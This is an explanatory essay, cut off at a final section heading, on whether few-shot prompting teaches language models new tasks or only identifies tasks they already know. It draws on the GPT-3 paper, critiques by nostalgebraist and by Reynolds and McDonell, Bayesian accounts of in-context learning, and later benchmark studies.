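# Does few-shot prompting teach a language model a task or locate one it already knows?

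## What the GPT-3 paper claimed about learning from examples

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. In few-shot prompting, the user gives it a few solved examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete. The model often does better on the new case with the examples than without them, and researchers have argued since 2020 about why. It may learn the task from the examples, or it may already be able to do the task, in which case the examples only show which of its abilities the user wants.

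The argument began with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen datasets and called its use of examples "meta-learning". They meant the term more cautiously than the paper's title suggests.

### Prompts, demonstrations and weights

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, developers run the model on a huge collection of text and gradually adjust the weights to improve its predictions. The model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages. OpenAI did not train it separately on translation or arithmetic, so any ability it has in either after pretraining came from predicting text.

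A user then gives the finished model a prompt, and the model continues it. Here is a short few-shot prompt for one of the puzzles in the GPT-3 tests:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
p.l!a n/e.t = planet
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

The first line is an instruction. The next two are demonstrations, each made of an input and its answer. The last line is the new case, and the right continuation is "reciprocal". The prompt would be one-shot with one demonstration and zero-shot with none. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, because that is how many fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 can process at once. For most tasks, they drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set.

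The usual method before this was fine-tuning, in which developers further adjust a pretrained model's weights on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model is unchanged once the prompt is gone. Brown and colleagues wanted an alternative to fine-tuning partly because large labelled datasets are hard to collect for every new task, and partly because a model tuned on a narrow dataset can learn to rely on accidental patterns in it. They also noted that people usually need only a brief instruction or a couple of examples.

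### A loop inside a loop

In machine learning, meta-learning usually means training a system on many tasks so that it can later learn a new one quickly. An outer loop changes the weights slowly over many tasks, and an inner loop nested within it adapts the system to the task at hand.

Brown and colleagues applied this picture to language models. The outer loop is pretraining. The inner loop, which they named in-context learning, is whatever adaptation takes place while the model processes a single prompt. Nobody designs the inner loop, but it can arise because ordinary text sometimes repeats the same small task, as in a vocabulary list or a page of sums. A model will predict the tenth line of a vocabulary list better if it uses the nine lines above, so training on next-token prediction favours weights that use earlier text in this way. The adaptation happens in the network's activations,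 the temporary values it computes as it processes the text, while its weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues compared this with RL2, an earlier reinforcement learning method that adapts in the same way.

The inner procedure can differ from the training procedure that produced it in how fast it learns and which patterns it favours, according to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of how neural networks combine known parts into new wholes. The review also notes that a problem can be new to the inner loop but familiar to the outer one. For example, a particular sum may never have appeared in pretraining even though thousands of similar sums did. "New task" is therefore ambiguous, and much of the later dispute depends on how the phrase is understood.

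The terms remain a little unsettled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still classes in-context learning as metalearning, of a "static" kind because the examples do not change the weights, but it reverses the loops, with the pretrained model as the inner one.

### Why the scores looked like learning

Many of GPT-3's scores rose as it was given more worked examples. If a student's marks did the same, we would naturally conclude that the student was learning from the examples. The figures below come from the full results in the appendix to Brown and colleagues' paper.

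| Task | Model size (weights) | No demonstrations | One | Several (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, % correct | 175 billion | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 (64) |
| CoQA, F1 | 175 billion | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 (5) |
| Symbol removal, % correct | 175 billion | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 (100) |
| Symbol removal, % correct | 13 billion | 0.9 | 6.6 | 27.3 (100) |
| Reversed words, % correct | 175 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 (100) |
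| French to English, BLEU | 175 billion | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 (64) |

TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, which GPT-3 had to answer without any text to consult. Its few-shot score beat the best fine-tuned systems working under the same restriction, which was a large part of why the result attracted attention. The score is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because the 64 demonstrations were other trivia questions, which would not normally contain the fact needed to answer the new one. That fact has to be in the weights already, and the examples can only help the model produce it in the right form.

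CoQA is a set of conversational questions about passages of text, and its F1 score measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Adding five demonstrations to the zero-shot prompt raised GPT-3's score by only 3.5 points. The zero-shot prompt already included earlier questions about the same passage, with their answers. These served as examples of the task, which is probably part of the reason the demonstrations added so little.

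Brown and colleagues based a second argument on model size. They trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million weights, and averaged their scores over 42 benchmarks. Zero-shot scores rose steadily with size, and few-shot scores rose faster. They wrote that the widening gap was "perhaps suggesting that larger models are more proficient meta-learners". They also warned that the average was a rough guide rather than a rigorous benchmark, and the individual results support this warning. On TriviaQA, the demonstrations added 15.7 points for the 13-billion-weight model but only 6.9 for the full GPT-3, which started from a much higher zero-shot score. On CoQA, the smallest model did slightly worse with five demonstrations than with none.

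The most striking case was symbol removal, the puzzle in the prompt above. Brown and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of examples and called the plots "in-context learning curves". The largest model's accuracy rose from 8% with no examples to 45% with one and about 67% with a hundred. The 13-billion-weight model improved far more slowly, and the smallest never got beyond about 0.1%. The curves look like those of a neural network in training, but the models' weights did not change. GPT-3 also improved with examples at restoring words with rotated or shuffled letters. Because these puzzles are artificial and the model could rarely do them zero-shot, Brown and colleagues concluded that it "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", though they could not be certain the puzzles were missing from the pretraining text.

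This is the paper's best quantitative evidence for learning, but the zero-shot baseline has a problem. All five word puzzles used the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word. In symbol removal, the letters are already in order and the model has to delete the punctuation and spaces between them, so the zero-shot prompt described the wrong operation. Some of the jump from 8% to 45% may have occurred just because the first example showed which puzzle it was.

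The failure on reversed words is also awkward for the paper's claim about learning from examples. A hundred demonstrations make the rule "write the word backwards" obvious to a person, but GPT-3 still got fewer than one in two hundred right. Part of the difficulty may be in carrying out the rule, since GPT-3 receives text as tokens of about 0.7 words each and has to break them into letters. But it had to do the same for the puzzles it could solve. Clear examples of a simple rule were evidently not enough for it to perform every task of this kind.

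### What the authors left open

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from prompts. In the paper's first footnote, they explained that they chose "meta-learning" to describe the structure of an inner loop within an outer one, and that they meant their terms to "remain agnostic" about whether the model learns a task from scratch in the inner loop or recognises a pattern from its training. By this definition, GPT-3 would count as a meta-learner even if demonstrations only ever identified tasks it already knew. None of the scores above could contradict the claim that GPT-3 is a meta-learner in this sense, or settle whether it was learning tasks or recognising them.

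"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" returns to the question in its limitations section, where it describes a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training data contains demonstrations just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. The paper suggests that different tasks might fall at different points on the spectrum.

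Their own results can be placed along this line, and most fall well short of the far end. Translation, they wrote, "clearly must be learned during pretraining". The French-to-English scores make the point vividly: a single sentence pair raised the score by more than 12 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and nobody learns French from one sentence. (The zero-shot prompt was also worded differently, as a question, so the example was not the only thing that changed.)

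In LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, examples help convey the answer format. Without them, a model cannot tell that the answer must be exactly one word. Several demonstrations in a fill-in-the-blank layout raised GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4%. A single demonstration lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because, as Brown and colleagues wrote, models need several examples "to recognize the pattern". On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, 64 demonstrations raised the score from 14.4% to 41.5%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions or the style of the answers were unlike the pretraining text and that GPT-3 had adapted to them.

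With arithmetic, it is harder to tell whether GPT-3 learned the task from the demonstrations or already knew it. It got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no demonstrations and all of them right with 50. On three-digit additions it went from 34.2% to about 80%. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not memorised the answers. But its high zero-shot score on two-digit sums suggests that it learned much of the procedure in pretraining. They wrote that adaptation to the task, "or at the very least recognition of the task", mattered for getting such sums right.

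"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" named word scrambling and the use of invented words as the tasks a model was most likely to learn from scratch. It also questioned whether learning from scratch is a fair standard, since it is unclear how much people ever learn that way. It argued that a model would still be an advance if it only organised the tasks from pretraining and identified them on demand.

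### The invented-word test

The test with invented words borrows an idea from research on how children acquire language, since a child can often use a word sensibly after meeting it once. Brown and colleagues made up six words and wrote a definition for each. A human wrote a sentence using the first, "whatpu" (a small furry animal from Tanzania), as a demonstration. GPT-3 then wrote sentences for the other five, and each answer stayed in the prompt as an example for the next word.

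All five were correct or at least plausible. For "Gigamuru", a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote of having one "that my uncle gave me as a gift" and loving to play it at home. For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it formed the past tense "screeghed" and wrote that two people "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then ate ice cream. Brown and colleagues found that sentence slightly awkward.

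Five sentences from one sitting are very little evidence. Brown and colleagues reported every attempt and did not retry any, but they judged the sentences themselves and gave no score. They did not compare the results with those from a prompt that left out the definition or gave a false one. The Gigamuru sentence would work equally well with the word "guitar", so it is evidence of little more than GPT-3 treating "Gigamuru" as the name of an instrument.

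Even so, this test can show something that the trivia questions cannot. If the word is truly invented, GPT-3 must have taken its link with musical instruments from the prompt, and in that narrow sense the model learned something new. But it had very probably seen the wider task, reading a definition and writing a sentence to match, many times in pretraining. Its training data included web pages and books, and dictionaries and language textbooks follow this pattern constantly. Five good sentences cannot show how much GPT-3 relied on the new definition and how much on its familiarity with the task.

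### The title and the footnote

Few readers would guess this caution from the title, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". In everyday English, a learner becomes able to do something it could not do before. The established machine learning term "few-shot learning" also suggests learning something new, and Brown and colleagues explained it as training on a broad range of tasks and then adapting rapidly to a new one. Their abstract compares GPT-3 with humans, who can generally perform "a new language task from only a few examples". The statement that the terms take no position on whether the model learns anything new is in a footnote, and the spectrum appears more than thirty pages in.

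The stronger reading became common. In a later blog post, the Stanford AI Lab credited the paper with popularizing in-context learning, which it described as a way for models to "learn tasks" from a handful of examples. The blogger nostalgebraist objected early, in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), and Reynolds and McDonell followed in 2021, arguing that the examples mostly direct the model to something it can already do.

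## The argument that examples only identify a known task

Nostalgebraist wrote about the GPT-3 paper on Tumblr when it came out in late May 2020, then combined two of those posts into *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. In it, nostalgebraist distinguished "knowing how to do it" from "knowing we are doing it right now". On this view, a model learns how to add from its training text, and the demonstrations in a prompt only indicate that the user wants addition. Nostalgebraist offered this as a guess at what Brown and colleagues had in mind, and then argued that their arithmetic tests were a bad way to examine it.

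### What a fiftieth sum could add

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 fifty solved sums before each new one. Nostalgebraist thought it was probably getting the answers through some mix of two abilities. It might have learned ordinary arithmetic from the numbers in its training text. In that case the examples should hardly matter, because a model that can only do ordinary addition doesn't need examples to show what the plus sign means. Or it might have a general ability to work out formal rules, so that it could also handle a "fake arithmetic" in which the plus sign meant something else. Then the examples would matter a lot. But this would be an astonishing ability to find in a language model, and nostalgebraist doubted that Brown and colleagues meant to claim it.

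Fifty examples seemed far too many for identifying a task the model already knew, since it was hard to see what the fiftieth could rule out that the first forty-nine had not. Nostalgebraist mockingly suggested a version of addition in which "52" means "37" and everything else is normal.

Nostalgebraist also pointed to a plot of GPT-3's scores on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against the number of examples. Scores rise with the first example and then stay fairly flat, roughly as one would expect if the examples only identify the task. Nostalgebraist admitted that the symbol-removal curves were more impressive.

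Several readers on LessWrong, a forum where the post also appeared, preferred the second explanation of the arithmetic. One was almost certain that GPT-3 was detecting the pattern as it processed the prompt, because examples improved its three-digit addition so much without changing its weights. Another saw no reason to assume that few-shot scores would level off with scale, since GPT-3 could do several tasks that smaller models could not, including arithmetic. Nostalgebraist replied that scores on individual tasks grew very unevenly with model size, and that this was not visible in the smooth average.

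The most useful thing to come out of the exchange was a better experiment. Nostalgebraist wanted to compare GPT-3's real arithmetic with its fake arithmetic, and a commenter suggested making up an operation, with examples such as 3@7=8 and 4@4=3. No amount of pretraining can tell a model what "@" means in that prompt, so it would have to get the rule from the examples. (Another commenter pointed out that plenty of people would fail this test too.)

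The fiftieth sum could raise accuracy slightly by suggesting that the writer is careful, without teaching the model anything about addition, though neither side gave this explanation at the time. GPT-3's training text includes writing by people who are bad at sums. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) wrote that much of a language model's job is to work out what mistakes the current writer is likely to make, and to make them too. Anyone could have written a single correct sum, so fifty in a row are better evidence of a careful writer.

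### Translation without examples

Nostalgebraist had no experiments of their own to offer. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, ran one on French-to-English translation. Their argument goes like this:

1. A few sentence pairs contain far too little French to teach a model to translate, so GPT-3 must rely mainly on vocabulary and grammar already in its weights.
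2. If the examples only tell GPT-3 that the user wants a translation, some other way of telling it should work just as well.
3. A prompt with no examples does work about as well.
4. The main function of the examples is therefore "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks".

They hedged the conclusion, writing that GPT-3 is "often" not learning the task from its examples. The third step is the one that needed evidence. They got it by changing the wording of the prompt, and the simplest version was just this:

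```
French: Le chat dort sur le toit.
English:
```

They scored the output with BLEU, which Brown and colleagues also used. It measures overlap by counting shared words and short word sequences, penalises translations that are too short, and runs from 0 to 100. Babbage and Curie are two of the smaller GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to paying users. The "master translator" prompt contains the French phrase, followed by a statement that a masterful translator flawlessly translates it into English.

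| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 style, OpenAI's published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3 style, Reynolds and McDonell's reproduction | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain "French: / English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

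On Curie, the plain prompt scored 33.3 with no examples, while the GPT-3-style prompt scored 27.9 with ten. Reynolds and McDonell emphasized this comparison, but it is between two different wordings. Keeping the wording fixed and adding examples is more revealing. Ten examples raised the GPT-3-style prompt's score by 9.2 points on Curie, and the plain prompt's by 0.1. On Babbage, the gains were 9.2 and 0.6. If the examples were teaching the model French, it is hard to see why they would help much only when the prompt was badly worded.

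Adding a single example to the plain prompt lowered Curie's score from 33.3 to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell found in the output that GPT-3 was treating the example as an earlier part of the same story, so content from the example appeared in the next translation. Ten unrelated sentence pairs make it much clearer that each pair stands alone.

The evidence has large gaps. OpenAI's published score with 64 examples is 38.3, five points above the best score Reynolds and McDonell got from Curie without examples. Limits on OpenAI's service prevented them from testing that many examples. Their reproductions also scored well below the published figures, with one example yielding 24.1 instead of 31.4. They suspected changes to the service or settings they did not know about. Whatever the cause, it may have lowered the scores that the plain prompt was supposed to beat. For Babbage, OpenAI's published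 one-example score is higher than every score Reynolds and McDonell got. OpenAI had also not disclosed the sizes of Babbage and Curie, so the match with the published 6.7- and 13-billion-weight models is an inference.

The main limitation is that the table covers only translation, the easiest task for Reynolds and McDonell's argument, since Brown and colleagues had already conceded that GPT-3 learned to translate in pretraining. Reynolds and McDonell wrote that small formatting changes also improved many of the other weak zero-shot prompts in Brown and colleagues' paper, especially for question answering, but they gave figures only for translation. The table provides no evidence about symbol removal, where the case for learning was strongest.

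### Translations that GPT-3 never attempted

A French sentence has many plausible continuations besides its English translation. Reynolds and McDonell gave the example of a prompt consisting of "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence. GPT-3's most common failure was to write another French sentence, as if the passage to translate had not finished. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, it sometimes produced blanks or underscores, like a worksheet for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell thought of a good prompt as one that leaves no reasonable continuation except the wanted one, and on this account a long list of examples is a reliable way to do that.

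These failures suggested a test. BLEU gives one score for a whole dataset, so it cannot distinguish a model that translates everything badly from one that translates well when it does translate but often outputs something else. The following example uses invented numbers and takes the overall score as a simple average over 100 sentences, which is not quite how BLEU works but is close enough here.

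| Case | Sentences attempted | Average score when attempted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With examples | 100 | 38 | 38 |
| Without examples, good translator that often doesn't try | 60 | 38 | 22.8 |
| Without examples, poor translator that nearly always tries | 95 | 24 | 22.8 |

Leaving out the sentences that the model never attempted closes the gap between zero-shot and 64-shot scores for the good translator and barely changes it for the poor one. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that GPT-3 would be more like the good translator, with the two scores becoming similar or even equal. They recommended that benchmarks report scores with and without unattempted items.

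The blogger janus ran a version of this test in a follow-up post, *Language models are 0-shot interpreters*. Nostalgebraist's 2021 post reports that the results seemed to confirm the prediction. According to that post, janus found that clarity mattered more than the number of examples, and that further examples added nothing once a prompt was clear enough. The follow-up is also relevant to OpenAI's argument from size. Larger models gained more from examples, but they also gained more from a bare description of the task, and this accounted for a larger share of their final score.

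One weakness of the test is that a model might attempt mostly the easy sentences. Excluding its failures would then inflate its score, so a fair comparison should score both prompts on the same sentences.

*Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023) found the same kind of failure in BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model. Without examples, BLOOM often answered in the wrong language or kept writing after the translation should have ended. Few-shot prompts reduced both problems and brought its scores much closer to the state of the art.

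### A sorting result and a concession

In a 2021 reply to nostalgebraist, janus gave an example that didn't involve translation. When asked to sort lists of five whole numbers, GPT-3 got 28% right with a description of the task in ordinary English and 50% with ten examples. It got 76% with no examples and a prompt written like Python code with documentation. The Python-style prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so janus concluded that GPT-3 already had the ability and the other prompts had failed to bring it out.

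This shows that a low few-shot score can hide an ability, but not how the ten examples raised the score from 28% to 50%. The result also only partly replicated on other models. Another LessWrong user tried the task on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, which sorted five-number lists easily with any prompt. On ten-number lists, it got about 60% without examples, whether or not the prompt looked like Python. Examples hurt again, lowering the score to about 25% when there were 32 of them. On Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, the same user found no meaningful difference between the prompts.

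Nostalgebraist suspected that GPT-3 had no general sorting procedure. It might instead be drawing on compressed memories of many programming tutorials, which often show a short list before and after sorting. If so, "locating a task" is slightly misleading, since there may be no single stored skill to locate. A prompt that looks like a tutorial would help the model draw on more of the relevant memories.

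In the same reply, janus conceded that GPT-3 is capable of meta-learning, and objected only that this view is often misleading, especially for translation. GPT-3 has to use what a long story has revealed about its characters and their world to continue it sensibly, and janus saw no reason it couldn't use a list of examples the same way. This is a large concession, because facts about an invented character can't have been in the weights beforehand.

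### Ability and guesswork in one score

If few-shot scores depend partly on whether the model picks the right task, they are a poor measure of what it can do. Nostalgebraist described two resulting errors in 2021. First, a model that could do the task may fail because the prompt didn't make the task clear, so its score understates its ability. Second, people comparing models of different sizes may mistake a larger model's advantage in identifying the task for an advantage in doing it. Suppose a small and a large model can both do a task 80% of the time once they are attempting it, but the small one identifies the task in 50% of cases and the large one in 90%. They will score 40% and 72%, even though they are equally good at the task itself.

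Nostalgebraist thought the first error was probably serious. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks as GPT-3 did with few-shot prompts. Either GPT-3 could do much more than those prompts showed, or its greater size had helped very little. The comparison is not entirely fair, since BERT-Large usually had more labelled examples. But nostalgebraist later added that P-tuning, which trains part of the input instead of relying on a person's wording, had made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE.

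The same post includes a forecast that has failed. Nostalgebraist expected larger models to be more reliable but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not, and expected little from their abstract reasoning. Current models are far better than either at mathematics and programming. In November 2021, nostalgebraist added a note about early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some abilities appeared quite suddenly at around 100 billion weights. The failed forecast does not refute the claim about examples, which concerns what a prompt does for a given model. If a model gains more abilities in training, a prompt can still work by picking out one of them.

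### Examples in newer models

Reynolds and McDonell had to arrange their text so that a translation was the natural continuation. Developers now train models to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a translation directly. They also train reasoning models to work through problems before answering. For instance, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek prepared thousands of examples of step-by-step thinking and then improved the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. If examples in a prompt mostly tell a model what to do, they should matter less for models like these.

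This has largely happened in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on the harder MATH. The examples showed full worked solutions, and every prompt also told the model to reason step by step. At first the examples appeared to help on GSM8K. But the usual scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, and without examples the models often put their answer somewhere else. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, strong models mostly did as well or better without examples. Much as with GPT-3's translation scores, the original zero-shot scores were low because of how the models formatted their answers, not because they lacked the ability.

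They also replaced half the text in the examples with "XXX". This made little difference in most settings, and the largest model they tested this way, with 72 billion weights, sometimes did slightly better. But two older and weaker models, LLaMA2-7B and the first Qwen-7B, improved significantly with examples even under the corrected scoring, so format can't be the whole explanation for them. Cheng and colleagues think the worked solutions supplied reasoning steps that these models struggled to produce on their own.

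Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that examples could make a model less accurate. Mathstral, a small model specialised for mathematics, solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems from the bare question and at most 74.2% with human-written examples. It did about as well with its own solutions as examples as it did with none, which suggests that imitating an unfamiliar style caused the drop. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, rose from 67.3% to as much as 80.3% with human-written examples. But it reached 81.4% with no examples when the prompt included the phrase "Let's think step by step", the kind of result Reynolds and McDonell would have predicted. These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights on a single test.

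Examples can lower the accuracy of larger models too. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning in altered versions of the real world. A May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 got everything right without examples, but only 88% to 98% right with them, depending on the rules of the world. Nearly all the other models also did worse with examples.

Outside mathematics the results are more mixed. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning with general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples added 25 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 16 for a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They did little for the models that were already good at the task, and Claude 3 Opus lost almost 7 points. The task uses an unusual definition of which conclusions follow, so some of the gain may come from the examples clarifying that definition.

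The largest gain for a capable model is in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), which tested models on images from materials science. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4o's score from 52.17% to 73.52% on one difficult set of questions, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples. The researchers suggested that examples can draw out specialist knowledge a model already has, and also that they improve its recognition of patterns. The 21-point rise is compatible with both explanations. GPT-4o may have known the material and needed to see what kind of answer the questions called for, or it may have learned from the examples how to tell one kind of image from another.

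## How finding a known task differs from learning a new one

Reynolds and McDonell wrote about locating a task in a model's "existing space of learned tasks", but they did not define that space or explain how a prompt selects a task from it. Without a definition, almost any few-shot result can be interpreted afterward as locating a task the model had already learned. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave the idea a mathematical form.

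### Inferring the task from the prompt

Xie and colleagues start their account with pretraining, where a document usually stays the same kind of document from beginning to end. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the next words better if it can infer the kind of document from the text so far, so training favours this ability. They call the hidden property that the model infers a concept. The same ability then works on a few-shot prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

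The formula is:

```
p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of
                     p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
```

Xie and colleagues use an integral instead of a sum because concepts may vary continuously. The left side is the probability of a continuation, such as "Polish". On the right, p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability "Polish" would have if the concept were certain. It is high if the prompt is a list of nationalities and low if it is a list of occupations. The last term, p(concept | prompt), is the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability (before the prompt) multiplied by the prompt's probability under that concept.

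The model's prediction is therefore a weighted average over all the tasks, with weights that shift in response to the demonstrations, so the model never has to choose just one. It doesn't compute this average explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, calls the process "amortized" inference, in which pretraining produces a network that approximates the outputs of Bayes' rule and inherits any assumptions built into the pretraining mixture.

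Suppose a task starts with a probability of 1%, and each demonstration is 20 times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each demonstration multiplies them by 20, so they rise to 20 to 99, then 400 to 99, then 8,000 to 99. Suppose also that the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly if it is doing this task and a 10% chance if it is doing something else.

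| Demonstrations | Probability of the task | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 17% | 23% |
| 2 | 80% | 74% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% |

The gains level off almost at once, and a fiftieth example, the one nostalgebraist asked about, would add nothing. But this depends on each demonstration being 20 times likelier under the right task. If each were only 1.2 times likelier, it would take 26 of them to push that task's probability above 50%. A slow climb over dozens of examples therefore doesn't prove learning. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derived a Bayesian curve for accuracy against number of examples, and it fitted the results of GPT-2 models as well as existing formulas did. The shape of GPT-3's symbol-removal curve therefore can't show whether the model learned the task or located it.

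A clear instruction can also replace examples, because the formula applies to any kind of evidence. An instruction that is 8,000 times as likely under the intended task as under the others provides as much evidence as three demonstrations. The Stanford AI Lab post treats instructions as direct observations of the concept. This would explain why the plain "French: / English:" prompt did as well without examples as with ten.

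If a task has a prior probability of zero, its probability stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues therefore had to assume that the model had already learned the concept behind the prompt.

### A test on artificial text

A few-shot prompt puts examples side by side that wouldn't follow one another in ordinary text. A biography, for instance, doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is misleading evidence about what kind of text this is. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top prediction still becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the joins obscure. Longer examples help because the inputs carry information, as does their pairing with answers.

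They then trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one concept, when the training text consisted of random transitions between tokens, and when the prompts came from five new concepts. In some settings the models did worse with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added, much as GPT-3 did on LAMBADA. Larger models did better even when they were no better at predicting the training text, which the theory doesn't explain.

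The formula idealises how language models behave. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior beliefs for statistics, cites evidence that these models break a rule that exact Bayesian learners must obey when the order of the data doesn't matter. The rule is roughly that a learner's predictions shouldn't drift in a predictable direction as it generates more data for itself.

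### Does every learner only locate?

A more basic objection to calling this "location" is that all learning may be location. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, argues that any learner, human or computer, must have a built-in space of hypotheses in the same sense that a Bayesian model has one. The argument is connected to a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that to learn a concept by testing hypotheses about it, you must already be able to form the right hypothesis. On this view, a child who works out what a new word means has also located something, so saying that GPT-3 "only" locates tasks would not distinguish it from any other learner.

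*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) distinguishes finding a known task from learning a new one by whether the model saw the input-to-answer function in pretraining. This distinction helps, but it doesn't settle cases where the model saw many similar functions but not this exact one. It is more useful to ask whether the space of hypotheses is a list of stored tasks or a broad family of rules with values that the prompt has to fill in.

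Suppose that in each task, the answer is the input multiplied by a fixed number, plus some noise. One learner has stored three multipliers: 1, 2 and 5. Another can use any multiplier but initially favors values near zero. Both get two examples, 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6, and must predict the answer for 4.

| Learner | Multiplier after 2 examples | Answer for 4 | Multiplier after 10 examples | Answer for 4 |
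|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Broad family | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 11.5 |

The ten examples are five copies of each pair, and the noise and the second learner's prior each have a variance of 1. The right answer is 12. More examples make the list learner more confident in the wrong multiplier, while the other learner's estimate approaches 3, a value it had not stored. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly. If the true multiplier were 2, both would end up near the right answer, so a task missing from the list is a much better way to tell them apart.

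This is a workable difference between locating a task and learning one, but it is a matter of degree. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analysed a learner whose known tasks form clusters. Examples change the probability of each cluster, which resembles locating a task, and also move the estimate within a cluster, which resembles learning one. Under mild assumptions, the first effect dominates when there are few examples and the second when there are many. Lin and Lee use this to explain why error sometimes rises before it falls as examples are added. The first few can point to the wrong cluster, and more are needed to move the estimate away from it.

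### Arithmetic with a changed plus sign

Nostalgebraist's "fake arithmetic" is a hard case for this distinction. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested a version in which every sum is one too high, so that 1+1=3. They gave six open models up to 32 examples, using numbers from 0 to 999. None of the examples had the same answer as the test question, so the models couldn't copy it. All six improved with more examples, and Llama-3 (8 billion weights) and Phi-4 (14 billion) were nearly perfect with eight examples.

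Ye and colleagues also looked at how Gemma-2, a 9-billion-weight model, does off-by-one sums. Its attention heads are components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At each example answer, some heads appear to register the mismatch between the expected sum and the one given. Other heads carry the correction forward to the new sum. With 16 examples and single-digit numbers, Gemma-2 got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When they replaced the output of six of the heads that carry the correction with their output on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, so its score fell to zero. Replacing six random heads made little difference. When they added the output of nine heads that carry the correction to a prompt that only repeats numbers, such as "2=2", the model's answers rose by one.

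So Gemma-2 combined ordinary addition, which it already knew, with a "+1" step that the examples called for. It probably didn't retrieve off-by-one addition as a complete stored task. The Stanford AI Lab post offers a way to fit such cases into Xie and colleagues' account. If a concept is made of several parts, a new combination can have a positive probability even though it never occurred in pretraining. This keeps the formula but gives up much of the original claim, because freely combining parts produce a broad family of possible tasks rather than a list of known ones, and the prompt has to supply the combination. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) accordingly examines which components of a concept a model recovers from its examples, and not just whether the examples help it predict.

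The weak point is that nobody has checked every document these models trained on, so Ye and colleagues could only call off-by-one addition "likely unseen or highly underrepresented" in pretraining.

### Small models with known training tasks

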